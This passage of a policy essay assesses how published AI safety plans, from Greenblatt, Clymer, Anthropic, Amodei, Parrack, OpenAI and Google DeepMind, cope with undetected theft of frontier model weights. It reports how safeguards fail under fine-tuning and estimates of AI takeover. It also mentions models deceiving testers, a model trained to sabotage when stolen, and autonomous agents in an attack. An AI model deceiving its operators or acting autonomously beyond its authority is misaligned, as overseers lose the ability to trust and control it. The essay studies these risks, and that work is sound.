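The results so far are poor. Hossain and colleagues tested five models defended with methods of these kinds, and all five failed, as did the other models in the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which a thief might do without trying to remove a safeguard. Inventors of such defences often report that their methods survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but according to Casper and colleagues' review, as Hossain and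 colleagues summarise it, the best survive only several hundred when other researchers attack them.

Combining methods helps somewhat. Circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using dangerous passages supplied by the researchers, which filtering alone could not do. But no combination held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can at most hope to make the process onerous. That could deter an amateur, but for a state, a few thousand extra training steps would be little work compared with training its own frontier model.

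### Weights that run only on particular hardware

If a developer keeps its weights encrypted, a thief who copies the file cannot use it without the key. But the weights are vulnerable while the model runs, because ordinary chips have to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing, which some cloud companies already offer, reduces this risk by keeping the weights in a protected part of the chip. Gekker and colleagues warn that it depends on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights, and that its designers did not build it to withstand a sustained attack by a state.

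Their proposed alternative is the secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the model's calculations inside. It would have no operating system, and its only connection to the outside would be a narrow channel for questions and answers. The weights would sit in write-once memory with no path to the output. If sensors detected someone opening the case, the device would erase its contents. Before loading a model, the developer could request cryptographic proof that the device was genuine.

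The module is still a proposal and has no experimental results. Gekker and colleagues aim to keep the loss in chip performance below 10 percent. They cite estimates from leading firms that developing cases that resist state attackers will take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete device to be several years from production.

Even a perfect module would protect only weights that had never existed outside it. The proposed module runs finished models, while training happens on thousands of connected chips elsewhere. A thief that copied the weights during training could run them on any chips with enough memory, including Huawei's. Changing the encryption key, much as one would replace the key to one of Kerckhoffs's ciphers, doesn't lock a copy that someone has already decrypted. Gekker and colleagues also list distillation as an unsolved problem, since the module still has to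 give answers.

Gomes would instead build the restriction into the chips, so that they limit how much computing they do on unverified work. This could hinder a thief that rents or smuggles new American chips, but existing chips have no such limit, and a state that makes its own chips can leave it out.

### What a thief would keep

None of these safeguards is likely to hold for long against a state that wants to remove it. Some of a model's good behaviour could still survive a theft, because the thief would want it too. A government that uses a stolen model for its own research needs honest reports of failed experiments, and would not want the model to pursue goals of its own. The table's second column is inference, since nobody has studied what thieves do with a stolen model.

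| Behaviour the developer trained into the model | Would the thief want to keep it? |
|---|---|
| Following instructions accurately | Yes |
| Admitting mistakes to the person using it | Yes |
| Not pursuing hidden goals | Yes |
| Refusing to help with weapons or break-ins | Not if the thief plans such attacks |
| Refusing to help deceive or spy on other people | No |

Training a model to behave well does little to stop a hostile state from using a stolen copy against others. It does more to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, which both the thief and the developer want to avoid.

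The thief may still damage behaviour it wants to keep. Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can accidentally weaken safeguards. Their test measured harmful answers and general knowledge, so it can't show whether a model that loses its refusals also becomes less honest. A thief that trained its copy heavily for research might make it deceptive without noticing, especially without the leader's monitoring and perhaps without its tests.

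A successor trained from scratch is a bigger problem because the thief has to teach it good behaviour again, and the stolen weights do not show how the leader did it. The thief could train the successor on examples from the stolen model, but the successor might then copy that model's answers without its honesty. This would matter more as the successor became more capable than the stolen model.

Training a model to work badly whenever it detects that someone has stolen it would teach it to deceive whoever is running it. The model could also wrongly detect a theft and deceive its own developer. A thief could try to remove this behavior with further training.

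### Giving safety methods away

The leader can supply what the thief's copy lacks by publishing its safety methods. It can do this without a lead, a treaty or an admission from the thief, whereas Plan A's rule making almost all AI research public requires a treaty. If there was no theft, the methods still help rivals that are catching up through their own work.

The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040* is, by its own description, a very rough draft. It assumes a careful leader one to twelve months ahead of its competitors. In one of the ways the race could end well, the leader finds a method for keeping ever more capable models aligned and shares it with those competitors. If the method requires few resources, they adopt it, and the world ends up with many aligned AIs from different developers. If it requires many, competitors who are racing hard will leave it out. The leader might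 then try to outrun them instead, which a theft would make much harder.

The burden a rival will accept from the method depends on what the rival believes. Suppose it thinks the method would lower its own chance of catastrophe by Δ. Let *H* be the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe, and let *C* be the method's burden in delay, compute and lost usefulness, measured in the same units. A rival that cares only about its own interests adopts the method when Δ × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is 100, a rival that expects the chance to fall by five percentage points would accept a burden of up to 5, while one that expects a fall of one point would accept only up to 1. The leader can therefore make adoption more likely by reducing the burden or by publishing evidence of the danger, such as examples of its own model deceiving testers.

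A theft changes both sides of this calculation. The leader's findings apply directly to the stolen copy, so the thief can use them with little extra work and has more reason to believe them. But a thief that has just caught up may think a month's delay would waste its best chance to get ahead, which raises *C*.

Data filtering comes close to meeting the condition. O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline used less than 1 percent of the training compute. But it also removed a good deal of harmless biology data, and a rival that sells its model to drug companies might object more to that loss than to the cost of the compute.

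The roadmap also considers a leader that stops making its models more capable, lets competitors overtake it, puts all its resources into safety and passes its results to whoever builds the most advanced systems. Because the leader would be giving up its lead, stopping would also be a credible signal to governments and competitors that it took the danger seriously. The roadmap expresses doubt that a company's chief executive would allow this. It also suggests that competitors might fail to use the methods well, but warns that this argument could be suspiciously convenient for a leader.

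A developer that pauses after an undetected theft may end up in this position without choosing it. Publishing its results during the pause would at least give the thief a chance to use them.

The main objection is that some safety methods, such as fine-tuning a model to follow instructions, also make models more capable. Rathi and Radford describe training after pretraining as a way of bringing out a model's existing abilities in a usable form. Rivals are most likely to adopt the methods that make their models more useful, so the easiest safety methods to spread may be the ones that speed up the race. A thief gains less than other rivals from methods whose benefits are already in the stolen weights, but it could use those methods to train a successor.

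A developer can reduce this problem by deciding separately whether to publish each result. Tests for deception, descriptions of how a model failed and evidence about which safeguards break probably add little capability, so it could publish them at once. It could hold back a training method that makes models much better at research, or share it only with developers that agree to conditions. Some safety tools could also be misused. A program that finds dangerous text in order to remove it could also help someone collect it, so a developer might give the program directly to other developers and publish only a description of how it works.

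## How do the published plans compare?

Some published plans for handling dangerous AI need a lead, some need a treaty, and some need neither. The four tests from earlier show how each would fare after an undetected theft: whether it still lowers risk (effect), whether its rules rest on observable facts (trigger), whether a mistaken belief in a lead does harm (false belief), and whether it includes a response to theft (response). The verdicts cover the plans as of early December 2026.

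### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the American safety group Redwood Research sorts strategies by political will, meaning how hard companies and governments are willing to try. In his plans, less political will means less time to work on misalignment, the problem of AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

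- Plan A needs strong international cooperation. It gives about ten years of slow, controlled progress with heavy investment in safety.
- Plan B needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years, which developers spend on safety.
- Plan C needs only a leading company willing to use its own lead of two to nine months. The company aims for a quick and possibly "janky" handoff, the point at which it turns safety research over to AI systems.
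- Plan D needs only a small team inside a company that otherwise makes little effort. The team has limited compute, gets what research it can out of the models, and prepares for a handoff that is plausibly safe.

Greenblatt tentatively puts the chance that AI systems take over at 7 percent under Plan A, about 45 percent under Plan D and 75 percent under Plan E, in which hardly anyone tries to prevent it. The AI Futures Project uses the names Plan A and Plan B for different proposals.

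Greenblatt's Plans B and C both rely on the leader using up its lead, so a secret theft directly undermines them. Suppose the leader stops improving its models for as long as it thinks its lead will last, while a thief improves a stolen copy at a quarter of the leader's usual pace. The leader ends up between two weeks and a little over two months behind under Plan C, and three to nine months behind under Plan B, where it pauses for longer because it believes its lead is longer.

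Plan B offers time to improve security. AI Lab Watch thought a developer would need at least about two years to reach SL5, so a government that had actually secured three years could protect the models trained near the end of that period. A company following Plan C has neither that time nor a government helping it keep spies out.

A theft would hardly affect Plan D. The team works on the company's own models and never counted on a pause, so wrongly believing the company has a lead wouldn't change its work. But Plan D also achieves much less, and a thief may not have even a small team of this kind. Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, where company staff and leaders matter most, so a good share of the effort would go into Plan C, one of the two plans most exposed to theft.

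### Clymer's careful developer

The safety researcher Josh Clymer describes something close to Plan C in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025). He works out what a hypothetical, fully responsible company called Magma should do. Magma could aim to replace its human safety researchers with AI systems, to bring about a long slowdown that all leading developers join, or to stop its own frontier work.

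Clymer would have Magma quickly build more capable models until they meaningfully speed up AI research. Until then, Magma would spend most of its safety budget on warning others about the risks, getting ready to have AI do safety research, and preparing very strong security.

The trigger is a good one because Magma can measure how much its models speed up its own work. Preparing security early is also sensible, since better security can't recover a stolen model. The plan's weak point is that Magma races to the frontier in the meantime. It does this to gain influence and have good models to study, but a thief could take the best of those models before the strong security is ready. Magma's other two possible aims don't require a lead, so it could switch to one of them if it discovered a theft.

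### Anthropic's 2028 paper

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two imagined futures. In the first, the United States and its allies tighten chip controls and disrupt distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the second, Washington leaves the loopholes in chip controls and distillation open, and Chinese models trail by only a few months.

Anthropic wants the lead partly because Chinese companies would otherwise hold it. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results by last year. It also expects a close race to push companies on both sides to release models without careful testing.

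The lead would rest mainly on compute. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites a study in which stricter controls leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It argues that the advantage compounds, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and so discover better methods. The proposed controls would cover smuggling, rented data centres abroad and the machines that make chips.

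The rest of the lead depends on keeping rivals away from American models. Anthropic asks lawmakers to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to help companies share information about them. These measures wouldn't hinder a rival that had stolen the weights, because it could distil from its own copy. Anthropic calls distillation industrial espionage, but its paper never mentions theft of weights.

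If a rival copied the best American model when the lead stood at 12 months, the lead in models would vanish, but the leader would keep its 11-to-1 advantage in chips. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the rival would work at about 30 percent of the leader's pace. Assuming the rival can't steal again, the leader would need about 17 months at full speed to get 12 months ahead, and almost three years to get 24 months ahead. The leader's extra compute would therefore let it regain its lead, but only if it kept racing, and the lead was partly meant to relieve the pressure to race.

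Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed while the American advantage is large, so a hidden theft would also weaken diplomacy.

Wrongly believing there is a lead does less harm here than under Plans B and C, because Anthropic's paper does not propose using the lead to pause.

### Amodei's pacing essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing the growth of AI models' capabilities, both because AI now does much to build the next generation of AI and because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

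He thinks earlier calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models are worth studying, and an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
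2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step still works well after a theft, because evaluators can report what they see inside the company even if a rival has its model. They could also help judge suspicious entries in security logs, which a company's board would struggle to do alone. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. However, each evaluator with deep access adds an account that an intruder could use.

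The second step, a slowdown within democracies, depends on the lead. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei himself accepts this limit. A slowdown that binds only companies in democratic countries would leave a state that had stolen one of their models free to go faster. The third step could bind that state too, if inspectors can count its chips.

In Amodei's plan, the lead depends on both compute and secrecy. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, measures against distillation, and stronger protection against model theft. So he treats theft as a danger, which the *2028* paper does not, but as one to prevent rather than one that may already have happened.

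Amodei wants a year or two for safety, which is about as long as the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hopes for in 2028 and longer than any current estimate of the American lead. A country that built such a lead could use it to slow down without falling behind, but an undetected theft would erase the lead before the country used it.

Amodei's follow-up essay of 30 November sets out principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full self-improvement, and pacing. Inspectors could enforce a speed limit without knowing how far ahead anyone was, but it would apply only where the law does. Lifland reads the essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small, and he doubts that it could.

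### Pacing on compute

Two analyses written after Amodei's first essay examine whether the United States can slow down without losing its lead. The ChinaTalk analysis concludes that it probably can, and that it might not need an agreement with China, because Chinese companies gain a good deal by following American ones. They copy methods that already work, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and learn from released models. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

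This argument fails if a rival steals the new model. The rival would have it from the day of the theft, so the longer wait would give it six extra months with a model that nobody else outside the company could use. A rule that delays release may therefore help the most dangerous rival unless strong security protects the unreleased model.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, explicitly addresses theft, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can erase it by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets. The lasting advantage is compute, which Parrack puts at about 9 to 1. Pacing would mean running AI research below full speed, for example by capping the compute that companies devote to it, while continuing to use and sell AI.

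Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models, as they would after a theft. On this estimate, the thief would work at a little over half the leader's full pace, about twice the quarter used in several examples above. A leader running at half speed would then fall about five days behind over six months. The Chinese counterpart in this estimate must be a far larger organisation than DeepSeek.

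Parrack suggests that the American side could, for example, spend twice as much compute on research as China does. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a company that started level with its rival and did this would be about 1.3 months ahead after six months. If it had 3.5 times the rival's compute, it would still have about two-fifths of its compute left for safety and security.

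At a 9 to 1 ratio of American to Chinese compute, if China put half of its compute into research and an American company matched that amount, China would have half a unit left for using AI and the United States would have eight and a half, 17 times as much. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every attacker. More defenders would help, but they wouldn't find every flaw.

The plan holds up as long as the compute gap lasts. Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its chips while America couldn't, and that export controls might fail. The first is serious because a Chinese state project with pooled chips and a stolen model might match the leader's pace. American companies would then have to pool their chips too, or give up most of the slowdown.

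### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how dangerous a model may become before it needs stronger protection. Its two upper levels are High and Critical. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level to work out further safeguards. A developer can test its own model for this level, so the rule doesn't depend on guesses about rivals.

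In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its protections stronger than the competitor's. Releases are public, so OpenAI can tell when the clause applies. The clause doesn't cover a thief that quietly uses a stolen model, because the thief releases nothing.

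OpenAI's 2025 framework concentrates on preventing theft. It requires security controls that make the weights of High-level models hard to steal, but does not specify how OpenAI's pace would change if someone had already taken them. A pause at the Critical level could therefore end with a thief ahead. OpenAI could use the rewrite to add a plan for its pace after a theft.

OpenAI's experience also shows that an observable trigger can still lead to disputes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that safety experts had accused the company of leaving out safeguards against misalignment when GPT-5.3-Codex reached High for hacking. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this model hadn't shown it could. The agents in the Hugging Face attack then reportedly ran by themselves for days.

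### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends SL3 or SL4 protection for model weights, depending on how far the model speeds up or automates AI research. It also explains more fully than most plans why theft matters.

The 2025 editions also address other developers. Google DeepMind recommends some of its protections for the whole industry, because they reduce the danger to society only if every relevant developer adopts them. Whether it adopts them itself may depend on whether others do.

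The first half of that argument is strong when applied to theft. If three American companies have models of about the same quality, a thief only has to break into the least protected one. Perfect security at the other two would protect their secrets but would not keep the capability from the thief. The second half is more worrying, because if each company waits for the others, all may stay as poorly protected as the weakest. A government could prevent this by setting one minimum security level for every company with a model of a given ability.

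The framework includes no plan for responding to a theft that has already happened. The company's longer safety plan of April 2025 divides dangers into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and focuses on technical answers to the first two. Structural risks are harms that arise from how several people, organisations or AI systems interact. A race that speeds up because one side secretly has the other's model is mostly a structural risk, so much of the damage from a theft falls outside the plan's focus.

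### The plans side by side

The plans that do best on the false-belief test, the most serious of the four, come first in the table. A plan is marked "silent" if it does not address the point.

| Plan | Effect | Trigger | False belief | Response | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040*'s Plan A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Partly | It limits chips on both sides, and the AI Futures Project has estimated what a hidden project could achieve. |
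| MIRI draft agreement | Partly | Pass | Pass | Partly | It limits chips and research on both sides, but 16 unmonitored chips could run a stolen model. |
| Parrack's pacing | Pass | Partly | Pass | Partly | The leader sets its pace by its rival's compute, which a theft doesn't change. |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Pass | Partly | Pass | Silent | Both sides slow down, provided each can check the other. |
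| Greenblatt's Plan D | Pass | Pass | Pass | Silent | A small team improves the company's own models and needs no spare time, though the benefit is small. |
| Clymer's plan | Partly | Pass | Partly | Partly | The company races to the frontier first, but two of its possible aims need no lead. |
| Anthropic's *2028* | Partly | Pass | Partly | Silent | Chip controls slow a thief, while barriers to distillation do nothing once it has the weights. |
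| OpenAI's framework | Partly | Pass | Partly | Silent | Its own tests start a pause, which a thief could use to get ahead. |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Partly | Pass | Partly | Silent | Better security can prevent the next theft but not undo the last one. |
| Mutual Assured AI Malfunction | Partly | Fail | Partly | Partly | States must see a project to sabotage it, and a thief's project may be small. |
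| Anthropic's policy | Partly | Fail | Fail | Partly | Its delay starts only with clear evidence of a lead and ends when the company doubts that lead. |
| Amodei's essay | Partly | Partly | Fail | Silent | Evaluators help in any case, but the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | Partly | Fail | Fail | Silent | The government spends one to three years that a theft may already have used up. |
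| Greenblatt's Plan C | Partly | Fail | Fail | Silent | One company spends a few months of lead with little help in protecting its weights. |

Several grades are close calls. OpenAI's framework could count as a pass on false belief, because the company can start a pause without believing it has a lead. It gets "partly" because the pause would still leave the company behind a thief it doesn't know about. The grades measure only how well a plan copes with theft. Greenblatt's Plan D does better in the table than his Plan C, but hardly anyone given the choice would prefer Plan D.

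Greenblatt's estimates of risk across his four plans rise as political will falls. Exposure to theft, however, is highest in the middle, where a country or company has enough will to slow down alone but not enough to get its rivals to join.

### What the sturdier plans share

The plans at the top of the table don't require anyone to know how long the lead is. *AI 2040*'s Plan A, the MIRI draft and Parrack's pacing all work through compute, the part of a lead that stealing models doesn't reduce.

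The two treaties also apply the same limits to both sides, so the leader doesn't fall behind just by complying. Parrack's plan gets part of this benefit without a treaty, because the leader adjusts its pace to stay at or above the rival's. The plan needs a good estimate of how much compute the rival uses for research, and a rival that wanted the leader to slow down could pretend to use less.

None of the top plans fully handles the harm a thief can do with the copy it already has. *AI 2040*'s Plan A reduces the danger over time as stronger models become available to everyone, and Parrack would use spare compute for defence. The MIRI draft would mainly prevent anyone from building something more dangerous.

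Nearly every plan is weakest on what to do after a rival steals the models. Most cover preventing theft, but only a few cover responding to it. The *AI 2040* estimates come closest to addressing this, since they at least include hidden computing projects as a normal part of the problem.

### What the sturdier plans cost in political will

Greenblatt's rough estimates suggest that greater political will could cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45 percent under his Plan D to 7 percent under his Plan A. Plan A would require an international agreement of a kind that neither the US nor China has come close to signing.

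Chip controls are much easier to enact. Anthropic points out that three consecutive American administrations have supported them, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. Politicians like these measures because they are meant to keep America ahead, and the chip controls are also useful after a theft. But a government that is trying to cut off China's chips may find it harder to persuade China to let inspectors count the ones it has.

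Slowing American research is harder to win support for. Kumari reports that President Trump opposes it and has argued that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. A cap on research compute like Parrack's would probably need a law, and American companies would feel the restriction long before voters noticed the benefit.

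Parrack responds that pacing may cause little or no slowdown. OpenAI has lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace could avoid some of these problems. The argument is plausible but rests largely on one company's experience in a bad year, and companies without such incidents might still expect a cap to slow them down.

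Lifland would try the most demanding options first, including a deal such as *AI 2040*'s Plan A or the MIRI draft. Someone who thinks such a deal is out of reach can still adopt the less demanding parts, such as evaluators inside companies and a common security standard, which need the consent of a few companies or one legislature.

### Why an author may choose a plan that needs a lead

A company's safety policy can commit only that company. Anthropic can't make China accept inspections, and a policy that depended on them would have no effect until China agreed. Greenblatt's Plan C is meant for a world where governments have already declined to help, so it makes little sense to criticise it for leaving out a treaty.

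Plan C should be compared with the developer's other options in that world. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan C lowers the risk of a takeover to 20 percent if the lead is real, but that the risk is 45 percent, the same as under Plan D, if a rival has secretly stolen the models. If the probability of theft is 0.3, the risk under Plan C is 27.5 percent, still far lower than under Plan D. If pausing on a false lead were worse than not pausing and raised the risk to 60 percent, Plan C would still be better as long as the probability of theft was below 0.625. Someone who thinks theft is less likely than that has good reason to prefer Plan C, although a hedged version could be better still.

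The choice also depends on the danger an author has in mind. Greenblatt worries about AI systems taking control from people. Safety work done during a pause on a false lead still makes the leader's own model less likely to take control, and the leader can share the results. In Anthropic's *2028* paper, the main danger is the Chinese Communist Party gaining power through AI, so a hidden theft defeats more of the purpose.

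An author can also have good reasons to leave out the response to a theft. If a company published the signs that would make it change course, a thief would know which signs to avoid, and a rival might be tempted to fake one. Companies and governments may have detailed plans that they don't publish, so "silent" in the table describes only the public text. Evaluators with the employee-like access Amodei proposes could confirm that a company has such a plan without revealing its contents.
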